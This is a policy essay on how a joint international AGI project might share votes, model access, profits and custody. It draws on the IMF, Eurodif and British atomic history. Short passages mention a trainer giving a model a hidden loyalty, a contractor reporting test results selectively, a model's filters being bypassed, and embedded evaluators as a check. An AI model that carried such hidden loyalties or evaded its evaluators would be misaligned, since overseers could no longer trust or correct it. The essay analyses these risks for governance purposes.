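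The most surprising omission from the list of major decisions is the start of a large training run. By the time members vote on deployment, the model exists, the money has been spent, and someone may already have stolen the weights. MacAskill does require a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy, which sets out in advance the safeguards a developer needs before it builds more capable models. A strict policy would restrain training indirectly, but someone has to judge whether a particular run complies. Unless the treaty treats that judgment as enforcement, which is a major decision, 52% of the vote is enough to make it.

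### What deadlock looks like

In December 2023 the IMF's governors agreed to raise every member's contribution by half, but the increase could take effect only when members with 85% of the contributions had consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and the other members could not reach 85% without it. The IMF's staff proposed moving the deadline from November 2025 to May 2026. A second paper with the same title, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), followed that May. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) explains that the next review of contributions can't finish until the US Congress approves the money for this increase.

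The IMF has coped because it could extend its existing loans from members in the meantime. Its rules also let a simple majority move the deadline, so the disagreement that blocked the increase couldn't make it lapse. An AI project that needed new money for each generation of models would fall several generations behind if it had to wait two years for one parliament.

Organisations have found some ways round deadlock. Intelsat lowered its voting threshold after sixty days without a decision, which let measures pass but weakened the members who were holding out. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling in a legal dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The major traders used stronger pressure to create the WTO. When some GATT members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major traders announced that they would leave and sign a new treaty, and everyone who wanted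 to keep trading with them on the old terms had to follow.

As that episode suggests, a voting rule restrains the largest member only if leaving would be worse for it than losing the vote. Four allies who blocked a release would know that the United States could leave an AGI project and take most of the engineers and at least half the data centres with it.

### Should stopping need fewer votes than starting?

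In MacAskill's plan, the United States can vote through a pause in training on its own, but its eight partners can't, even if they all think the run is about to produce something dangerous. They would have to use the kill switches, which MacAskill would give to every founder's leaders so that they could shut down the project's data centres if the United States tried to seize them. Shutting down the data centres is a drastic response to a safety concern, and he concedes that the United States might not accept the switches.

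There is a good case for making a run or release easier to stop than to approve. A mistaken pause sets the project back some weeks, which it can partly make up, while a mistaken run or release may do permanent harm. The member that notices a problem may also be in a small minority at first, because when several national teams test the same model, a real danger will probably show up in one country's results before the others have repeated the test.

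The objections are serious, though. A government could use a pause to extract something unrelated, such as a bigger share of the profits. A rival state that wanted to slow the project would need to persuade or bribe only one or two members. And a pause helps anyone outside the agreement who keeps training, so it does much less harm to a project with a long lead than to one with a short lead or none.

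Limits on the right to halt a run could meet most of this concern. Suppose any three founders could halt a run for 30 days, but each founder could sign only one such request a year. Nine founders could then impose at most three pauses a year, or 90 days in total. Without the signing limit, nine founders could form 84 different groups of three, enough to halt a run for almost seven years. The members would examine the evidence during the pause, and extending it would need five founders. MacAskill's project could keep its lead even after 90 days of pauses. The smaller of the two advantages he suggests is a run three times the size of rivals' largest, and rivals would need about eight months to match it even if their largest runs grew fivefold a year. A project of middle powers that was already a year behind might reasonably want to require more than three founders for a pause.

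MacAskill mentions another arrangement, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, that requires no vote. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. MacAskill offers this as a milder substitute for the kill switches, but it is a weak way to stop a training run. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight partners would have about 22% of them, and the Americans could continue more slowly with the rest. A member could also destroy its chips only once. The threat might deter a blatant takeover, but no member would destroy billions of dollars of its own equipment over a worrying test result, which is when members most need to be able to stop.

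If a model is easy to halt, members could also use that power to cut others off. MacAskill makes deploying a model a major decision but doesn't mention withdrawing one. On a literal reading, the United States could therefore deny a model to other members with its 52% of the vote, which is enough for ordinary decisions. It could repeat the June 2026 order, and the treaty would allow it. The treaty could prevent this by requiring every halt to apply to all members, including the one that asked for it. Americans lost the models too in June, which may have helped to end the order quickly. But a listed group of American firms and agencies got Mythos 5 back first, so the rule would also have to cover how access is restored.

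## Who would get to use the models, and who would get the profits?

Besides voting power over a model, a member needs some way to use it, which proposals usually call "access". That word covers at least six different rights.

### What "access" can mean

Holding the weights without conditions gives a country the most complete right to a model, and a licensed copy gives it less. Belfield suggests that an American-led project could send its weights to an approved company or agency in each partner country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it at home under supervision. He compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations elsewhere. Alternatively, he suggests the project could offer API access from its own machines, which are easier to guard than local copies but respond more slowly.

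A partner might also have a set number of hours a year reserved on the project's chips for its own work. It might receive technical knowledge, mainly training methods, which its researchers would learn by working in the laboratory. Or it might receive a share of the profits, which would not in itself let it use the model.

API access can end overnight, as it did in June 2026, and so can reserved computing time if the chips are abroad. Dividends can stop overnight too, although the partner still owns its shares. It is much harder to take back a copy of the weights on a partner's own computers, or what its researchers have learned. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, had no part in its decisions, and could not get the bomb from the Americans after the war. But British scientists took home what they had learned, and Britain tested its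 own bomb in 1952. Knowledge of AI methods would probably go out of date much sooner.

### The tiers in MacAskill's plan

The draft treaty that Forethought published gives these rights to different countries in different amounts.

| Tier | Use of the models | Money | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | May buy API access to models the project opens up | Profit in proportion to investment | Votes, frontier chips, data centres at home |
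| Later members | The same | Profit in proportion to investment | Votes and frontier chips (companies get no votes) |
| Non-members in good standing | The same | A share of 10% of the equity | Trade in AI products, a promise about sovereignty |
| Everyone else | None | None | Excluded from all AI-related trade |

Founders would have limited use of the models. Like everyone else in the top three tiers, they could buy API access to whatever the project makes available. They would have no right to use a model that the project keeps internal, which could well be its best one. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights but could not run the model with that part alone.

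To be in good standing, a country must respect the training limit and must not have attacked a member. MacAskill's summary describes "cheap restricted API access" for such countries, but the treaty text specifies only that they can buy access, not that it will be cheap. The price matters because in low-income countries the standard $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

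The project promises countries in good standing that it won't use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people within their borders. Members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, and the United States might hold two thirds by itself at first. One such vote could take away a country's API access, its share of the profits and its protection against AI attack. This would happen when relations were at their worst and the country most needed the protection. An independent panel could instead judge whether a country had broken the rules, since both tests for good standing are questions of fact.

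### Dividing the profits

Under MacAskill's plan, investors would hold 90% of the project's equity, and countries in good standing would get the other 10% without paying. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among the countries and half in proportion to their populations. For example, if all 184 UN members other than the nine founders were in good standing, they would have about 7.5 billion people between them. If the project then paid out $100 billion in a year, each country would get about $27 million plus 67 cents per inhabitant.

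| Country | People | Equal half | Population half | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $27 million | $7,000 | $27 million | $2,700 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | $27 million | $160 million | $187 million | $0.78 |
| India | 1.47 billion | $27 million | $980 million | $1.0 billion | $0.69 |

If the whole 10% were divided by population, each person would get $1.33. Countries with more than about 41 million people, the average for the group, would get more this way than if every country got an equal share. Most countries are smaller, but most people live in the larger ones. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, they would get about $14 each.

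If profits were divided by investment instead, the United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 per American, though it would also have paid for most of the project. A country with nothing to invest would get nothing. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a single American company whose shares people and state investment funds all over the world could buy. This proposal has the same weakness, because most of the buyers would presumably already be rich.

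The best rule depends on the purpose of the payments. If they are meant to relieve poverty, need is the obvious basis. If they are meant to persuade countries not to build dangerous AI, MacAskill's formula works badly. Tuvalu gives up nothing by not training frontier models, whereas China would have to stop its leading developers in return for about $1 billion of every $100 billion. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a state asked to give up an advanced AI programme may want a share of control as well as benefits. Under MacAskill's plan, China would have to buy its share of control.

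The 10% would also pay nothing in any year when the project reinvested all its income, as a frontier developer might for a long time. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, suggests a tax that would avoid this problem. Governments would tax the use of AI, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so even a country with no AI companies or chips could raise revenue. No foreign shareholder would have to agree, but the country's own users would probably pay part of the tax, and the revenue would disappear if the supplier cut the country off.

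Some proposals would share AI profits without a joint project. Under the Windfall Clause, which Dennis and colleagues describe, companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a related Windfall Trust for all living people. Companies may not keep such promises once the money is large. OpenAI began with a cap on its investors' returns, then set out to remove it to attract more investment. Governments are not much more reliable. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries met the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Assigning equity in the treaty would be a stronger commitment, if countries could keep the shares. Under MacAskill's draft, any country that loses its good standing also loses the benefits, so countries would not fully own the 10%.

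For poorer countries, use of the models may matter more than dividends. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most countries won't accept binding limits on AI unless the same agreement gives them access. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries think the help fell short. He wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". He proposes funding regional computing centres and the adaptation of open models to local languages, which would give countries something they can keep. But API access wouldn't help the roughly one third of humanity that is still offline.

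### Scarce computing time, military use and exclusive rights

A right to use a model means little if the operator has no spare chips. Chips used to handle members' requests can't be used to train the next model at the same time, so a project that wants to keep its lead will be tempted to ration use. Under MacAskill's draft, dividing computing time is not a major decision, so the United States could settle it alone.

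Suppose a project can answer 100 million requests an hour, and Americans send 160 million while the other members send 40 million. Cutting everyone's requests by half would leave the other members with 20 million. If they had reserved 30% of the capacity, they would get 30 million. Selling to the highest bidder would probably leave them with fewer than 20 million. Reserved shares leave chips idle when demand is low, but members could rent out the capacity they didn't need.

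Someone also has to decide which users get priority within each country's share, for example whether a hospital comes before a video game company. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public computing centres put public-interest uses first, with published criteria and independent review.

The draft treaty has no specific provisions on members' armed forces. Under Belfield's F-35 model, the United States would have priority. Other members could ban military use, but they could enforce the ban only if the models were used through an API, where the operator sees the requests. An army would want its own copy of the weights so that nobody else could see what it was doing. Military use could also make a shared data centre a target. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the sites' computing power supported one side's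 military operations. Banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

Exclusive commercial rights could make membership nearly worthless without anyone breaking the treaty. Under MacAskill's plan, a two-thirds vote could transfer the project's intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to one or more private companies. If a single company got an exclusive licence, members' firms would have to buy from it at whatever price it set. The company could reasonably argue that it needed some protection to recover the cost of building a service, but frontier models lose value so quickly that even a six-month exclusive licence could cover nearly all of the period in which a model is valuable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) wants members' firms to have guaranteed, cheap access to the joint model, which would rule out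 an exclusive licence unless the price was fixed in advance.

### What Iran got from Eurodif

Iran once had a contractual right to a share of a foreign plant's output but never received any of it. In 1974 the Shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build a uranium enrichment plant for Eurodif, a company that France owned with several partner countries. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977.

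Iran pulled out first, although people sometimes tell this as a story of French bad faith. Its revolutionary government cancelled the agreement in 1979, the year the plant opened, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at the time. The French companies wanted compensation, and in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, the French courts had to consider whether the companies could seize the loan repayments due to Iran.

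The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion, including interest, and the French firms received compensation for their losses. American prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so the money was probably worth less than what Iran had lent. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

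Iran kept an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, because it owned 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium. By then France was also blocking Iran's dividends, because the UN had imposed sanctions on Iran's atomic energy organisation.

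Iran is an extreme case, since few countries fall out with their partners so completely, and Eurodif did supply the partners that stayed on good terms with France. But its design left all of them dependent on France, because it operated solely under French law and only France had the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today notes that this made it hard for the other partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment. It contrasts Eurodif with Urenco, an enrichment company that operates under a treaty between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands and gives its partners more equal status. Eurodif's design was deliberate and had an advantage, because partners without access to the technology could not use it to make weapons. A joint AI project that offered only API access would make the same tradeoff.

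### Which rights would survive another June order?

The Eurodif case suggests that a host can withhold deliveries and dividends but finds it harder to take away money already repaid or shares already owned. The June 2026 order took effect much faster, and it affected countries on good terms with Washington. The table assumes a similar order against a joint project whose main laboratory is in the United States.

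| Right | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The copy keeps working, but updates and new chips might stop |
| A licensed copy at home | It depends on who runs it |
| API access | It ends, unless machines outside the order's reach can take over |
| Reserved computing time | It ends in the United States and may continue on members' own sites |
| Technical knowledge | Researchers keep what they know but lose entry to the laboratory |
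| Share of profit | The shares survive, but income falls as foreign customers leave |

The right to a licensed copy is the hardest to judge. If the licence holder in Germany were an American cloud company, it would almost certainly obey the US government. A German public agency could refuse, though American export rules can apply to American technology even after it has left the United States. Who holds the licence therefore matters a great deal to members that choose this right.

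In February 2026, four months before the order, *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) warned the G7 that access to AI was "fragile and reversible". It called for binding access rights and continuity clauses, which would oblige a supplier to keep a service running. Continuity clauses would help most if the project ran its API from at least two countries, so that one government could not stop the whole service. MacAskill's plan already puts half the computing power outside the United States. The Oxford blueprint adds that members with different interests would make it harder for a project to withhold a model from everyone else. That may be true when members vote, but there was no vote on the June order.

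### Does wider access make theft and misuse more likely?

Copies and second sites protect members against being cut off, but they also put the model in more places. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could help people build weapons or run intrusive surveillance. The model could also be stolen, and Belfield expects American officials to think of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that American security services would guard the project's data centres. But that reply doesn't cover the licensed copies he would send abroad.

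Supporters of sharing answer that tiers of access can limit the risk. Dennis and colleagues favour "structured access", in which outsiders use a model through an API that restricts what they can change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers publish the weights of more capable models only once they have shown that this is safe. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues' *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) combines sharing money and technology with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

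Tiers reduce the number of people who can misuse a model's most dangerous abilities, but they rely on safeguards that can fail. Researchers got round Fable 5's filters within three days of its release. Anthropic could respond with a new filter because it ran the model itself, but it could not have updated copies that other people held.

MacAskill's tiers also set access by country, although much misuse comes from individuals. They would give a criminal in Toronto a founding member's access and deny any access to a hospital in a country that had lost its standing. Dennis and colleagues see a deeper conflict, because the controls that make sharing safer also let the supplier put pressure on the countries that depend on it.

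A treaty could ease this conflict by letting the operator suspend a suspicious user immediately, in any country, but requiring a vote of the members to suspend a whole country. The members might have to keep serving a government that was itself using the model for attacks until they voted, so they would need to vote within days.

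## Could the host country or the contracted company take the project over?

A treaty can promise every member access to a model, but the country hosting the data centres may break that promise. The United States did roughly this to Britain after the Second World War.

### How Britain lost its place in the atomic project

Britain had an atomic weapons programme, code-named Tube Alloys, before the United States had a serious one. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which merged it with the American Manhattan Project. They agreed not to use the bomb against other countries, or pass information to them, without each other's consent. Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian formed a Combined Policy Committee to oversee the work, so the junior partners had more formal say than Belfield's account suggests. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of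 the bomb on Japan.

The agreement was weakest on the design and operation of large plants, for which the two sides would make whatever arrangements seemed useful at the time. Scientists working on the same problems, by contrast, would share everything. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war, because the Americans were paying for most of the work. Thirteen months later, according to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it.

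Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his officials could not find the American copy of that second document. In November his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum promising Britain and Canada "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help building a reactor to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by Arneson, who handled atomic energy at the State Department. Arneson adds that American officials also disliked the idea of such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

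Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. The act banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Anyone who passed on restricted data to help a foreign country, even an ally, could go to prison for up to twenty years. During the debate over the bill, the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, made sharing harder to defend. British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written days before.

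Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that his country had given up its own wartime work for the joint project and deserved help in restarting it. He had no court to take this to, and Britain's main leverage was its uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Britain soon held far more than it needed while the American programme ran short, so the Americans resumed negotiations. Under a deal of January 1948, the Americans got most of the available ore. Britain got only exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, and also gave up its say over the use of the bomb.

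Building its own bomb worked better for Britain. In 1949 the Americans offered to supply bombs if Britain cut back its programme, but Britain did not want to depend on another country for them. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In July 1958 the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials and technology. Congress had loosened the law in 1954, but sharing on this scale resumed only when Britain had nuclear technology to offer in return.

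MacAskill's plan bars members from training frontier models outside the project, so a partner that lost access would start with no programme of its own. Britain also started without one in 1946, but it had scientists who had spent the war at Los Alamos. A partner would have similar expertise only if it had placed enough of its people in the project's laboratory. Partners would be safer with a public treaty, ratified by the US Senate, that lists exactly what they must receive. Even then, a later act of Congress could override the treaty in American courts.

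### Splitting the key

MacAskill's plan includes three physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. The draft treaty that Forethought published includes only the first safeguard, and it would allow all the computing power outside the United States to be in one country.

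The third safeguard relies on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a single key and split only the key, which is much shorter than the weights.

Suppose the key is the number 5 and any two of three holders must be able to rebuild it. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap around as on a clock with hours 0 to 10, where 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. Each holder gets one point on the line.

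| Holder | Calculation | Point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 | (1, 8) |
| B | 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which becomes 0 | (2, 0) |
| C | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, which becomes 3 | (3, 3) |

If A and B compare points, they see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step. On this eleven-number clock, going back 8 is the same as going forward 3, so the line rises by 3 at each step. One step back from A's point, at x = 0, the line's value is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the key. Any other pair gets the same answer. A alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through (1, 8) is equally likely to have started at any of the eleven numbers.

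To require six holders out of nine, the project would use a curve with five random numbers instead of a line with one. Six points determine such a curve, but five leave every key possible. *NOMAI* (2026), a paper on joint training with private weights, uses this general scheme, in which the secret is the curve's value at zero and each party holds one point.

Four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked by refusing to cooperate. But six of the eight partners could unlock it without the United States, even though the voting rules give the United States a veto over releasing weights. American negotiators would probably ask for a second layer of encryption, with a key held by the United States. The partners might accept this, since the United States still could not unlock a model alone.

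### What happens once the model is running

Encryption protects a model in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question or continue training, and a busy model might stay unlocked for months. Suppose six founders unlock it in January and the American government seizes the data centres in June. The weights would already be decrypted there, so the government would not need anyone's part of the key.

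Some chips keep data encrypted except while they are working on it, but this offers limited protection against whoever owns the building. According to *CloakLM* (2026), an attacker with physical access could recover the weights even from protected hardware by inserting a device that reads the traffic inside a server or by probing the chip's memory. A government would not need to attack the hardware if it could compel the staff. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it.

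Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without giving anyone all of it. In principle, the holders of a split secret can calculate with their parts without rebuilding it. To add two secrets, each holder adds their own parts. Multiplication takes more work. If each secret is encoded as a line, two holders can recover it together, but multiplying two lines produces a curve that takes three holders to recover. The holders have to exchange messages after each such multiplication to get back to a line, which would be very slow for a frontier model.

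*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes another design, in which each participant runs only a slice of the model. The slices change over time so that those collected at different moments don't fit together. But the design assumes the work needs far more computing power than any one participant can supply, while MacAskill's project would have half its computing power in one country.

The most relevant proposal is to make the chips themselves enforce the members' agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several governments could control such chips together. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large fraction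 of the main participating states had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock unless the states renewed it. If two blocs feared hidden back doors, each could supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock whenever the processors' results differed.

With this limit, a host that seized the building could use the chips only until the next renewal, but three months is long enough to do a lot with a frontier model. Having the rules expire every week would shorten that period, but then any diplomatic quarrel could shut down a hospital's AI service. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could keep their veto over the research chips while letting the chips that serve users fall back on a basic set of permitted tasks. That seems the best compromise, although they warn that the fallback would be very hard to build at first.

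None of this hardware is ready. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among priorities in AI security, but developers still have to design it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years.

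Factories could also sabotage the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors closely examine about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But stealing a model may take only one tampered device, which they would have a 0.1% chance of catching.

### A switch that every member holds

Shut-off switches need no new cryptography, but a single government could use one for blackmail or sabotage, much as it could misuse a right to pause training. A simple switch on the power supply might not stop a takeover, because the host's engineers could rewire it.

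The renewals that Aarne and Petrie propose could replace the switches. Members would then choose how many signatures the chips needed to keep running, which would also determine how many founders could stop the chips by refusing to sign together.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Founders who can stop the chips |
|---|---|
| All nine | Any one |
| Six | Any four |
| One | Only all nine together |

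Requiring six signatures would let four worried partners stop a takeover without giving any single member the power to blackmail the rest. Four members acting together could still do so. Aarne and Petrie point out that some people might welcome such pressure, because weaker states could use it to demand safer development or a fairer share of the benefits. A member that had secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips would be more dangerous, because it could refuse to sign and keep its chips running while everyone else's stopped.

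### Does adding members make theft easier?

The spies in the atomic project included senior officials as well as scientists. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who sat on the Combined Policy Committee in 1947 and 1948, was working for the Soviet Union. A joint AI project would have more committees than a private company, and staff from more countries.

If each of nine members had a 2% chance a year of employing a spy who got the weights out, the project would have about a 17% chance of losing them that year. This overstates the risk for a project that keeps its weights in one place, because a thief could not unlock them with one member's part of the key. The risk depends more on the number of people and buildings with access to the unlocked model than on the number of member countries.

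*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it might take to resist a state that spent up to $1 billion and several years trying to steal a model's weights. The draft standard, written with security staff from the leading developers, calls for keeping weights in enclaves that each occupy a single building, with outgoing connections too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Copying out a one-terabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second, for example, would take almost four months.

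These rules conflict with MacAskill's plan to spread the computing power over several countries. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites might be infeasible if large amounts of data had to travel on encrypted disks. A project that followed their draft would probably train each model in one country and use the half of its chips located elsewhere to run finished copies or train smaller models. Each of those copies would need its own equally secure building.

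Security vetting also gives the host more say over who works at the laboratory. The 1946 act required an FBI investigation for access to restricted data. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states and think governments may have to help. If the laboratory were in the United States, American agencies would presumably do much of the vetting, and they could turn away a partner's scientists without breaking any rule on access. The treaty could let a joint panel of members' security services decide instead, but each service would have to trust the others' files.

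### The contractor

Under the draft treaty, the project would own the models and everything else its work produced. That would help in a lawsuit, but the contracted company's engineers would still know how to train the next model, and most member governments would not. A company that fell out with the members could lose the contract but keep its staff. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites while other firms built them, whereas an AI contractor might design, build and run the whole system.

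The company could also exploit its position without openly breaking with the members. It would have the newest model months before they saw it, and could use the model to speed up its own work or report test results selectively. Even if the members agreed on the model's values, company employees would train it, and one of them could give it a hidden loyalty. An American company would also have to obey orders from the US government, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

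The members could reduce these risks by splitting the work. One company might train the models, a second run the data centres and a third test the results, so that nobody could both alter a model and certify it. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize any critical operation on the most sensitive models. A joint project could require one to come from the contractor and the other from the members. It could also place members' engineers in the training team, so that a second group could eventually do the work. These measures would slow the project and let more people see the company's methods. They would also do little to protect the project from the host if all the companies were American, so at least the overseas data centres should have an operator from another country.

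Inspectors inside the company could help catch less visible abuses. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst problems may arise while a company is using it internally. It adds that the danger often depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wants to do such work itself, but its reasoning applies equally to a contractor that misuses an unreleased model.

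Anthropic tried this in October 2026, when it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR used the access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

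Some critics doubt that this kind of inspection restrains a company much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the access began that METR had too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't take away. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

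A joint project could fix some of these problems. The members could appoint the inspectors, make the inspectors' access a condition of the contract, and let them report to the founders without redactions. The contractor would resist showing its trade secrets to nine governments, so the full reports might have to go only to a small committee with security clearance. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier training and many of them know one another. Inspectors also can't stop anything themselves. Their reports would have more influence if they arrived before each renewal of the rules on the chips, when four founders could refuse to sign.

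### A member too far ahead to care

A member that no longer needs the others can ignore all these arrangements. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth nothing. A bloc gains by breaking the agreement if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by its own chance of winning, is more than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a bloc gains by leaving only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning, so two evenly matched blocs would stay. But a leader whose models were already speeding up its own research might put its chances at 95%, which makes leaving worth about 1.28 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95). It would then leave unless it put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 30% or more. Its partners could lock the chips they controlled and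 stop selling it chipmaking machines, but neither would help much if the leader already had enough unlocked chips at home. They would therefore have to press for stronger guarantees early, while the leader still needed something from them.

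## Does a joint project spread power or concentrate it?

Votes, split keys and inspectors would divide power among a project's members but would not limit the project's total power. Nine governments could share every decision fairly and still leave the other 184 UN members with less influence over AI than they have today.

Whether a joint project spreads power therefore depends on what it replaces. In the proposal that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill thinks his coalition would constrain each country more than an American government project would, and would be more feasible than a UN project. But he lists "concentration and abuse of power" among its possible drawbacks compared with regulated private companies.

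### The case that it spreads power

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. Each government would fear that the others might shut it out, so it would insist on checks before joining. Few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. The Intelsat talks give some support to the point about checks. The Europeans demanded limits on the United States, though the first agreement gave them mostly a power to delay and a promise of new terms.

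*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates the argument with a simple model. Suppose any one leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20%. If four leaders would have to cooperate, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

This assumes that the four leaders go wrong independently, but democracies often share wars, recessions and political moods. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who replied to the post, warned about failures that happen together. If events raised every leader's chance of going wrong to 80% in one period out of ten, and it was about 13% the rest of the time, the average would still be 20%. But the chance that all four go wrong would rise to about 4%, which is 26 times the original figure, though still a fifth of the risk with one leader.

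The number of leaders who must cooperate matters more. In MacAskill's own plan the United States can decide most matters with its 52% of the votes, so those decisions need only one leader and the risk returns to 20%. Major decisions need six, but only if the treaty includes the founders' rule that he left out of his draft. A host government could also seize the data centres without a vote. The model is therefore a good argument for a coalition only if the coalition has strict voting rules and shared custody.

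MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the eight countries they consider most likely to join a project. This difference supports choosing those countries over a global body, though nearly a third of their people still approved of such rule.

The case also rests on the project's monopoly, because a developer without close rivals can stop to fix a problem without losing its lead. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill argues for saving the pause until late in the process. He expects AI systems to do most of the safety research once they are good enough, so a month's pause then would produce far more research than a month's pause now.

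The monopoly need not cover all AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests restricting the most dangerous capabilities while speeding up helpful ones. A project that controlled only the dangerous capabilities would have less power over everyone else, but its members would have to agree on which capabilities those were. That would be hard with systems like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model.

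### The case that it concentrates power

The best-known argument on the other side, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also comes from Forethought. It concludes, very tentatively, that merging the Western developers would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Hadshar also co-wrote it, so the question is unsettled even within one small research group.

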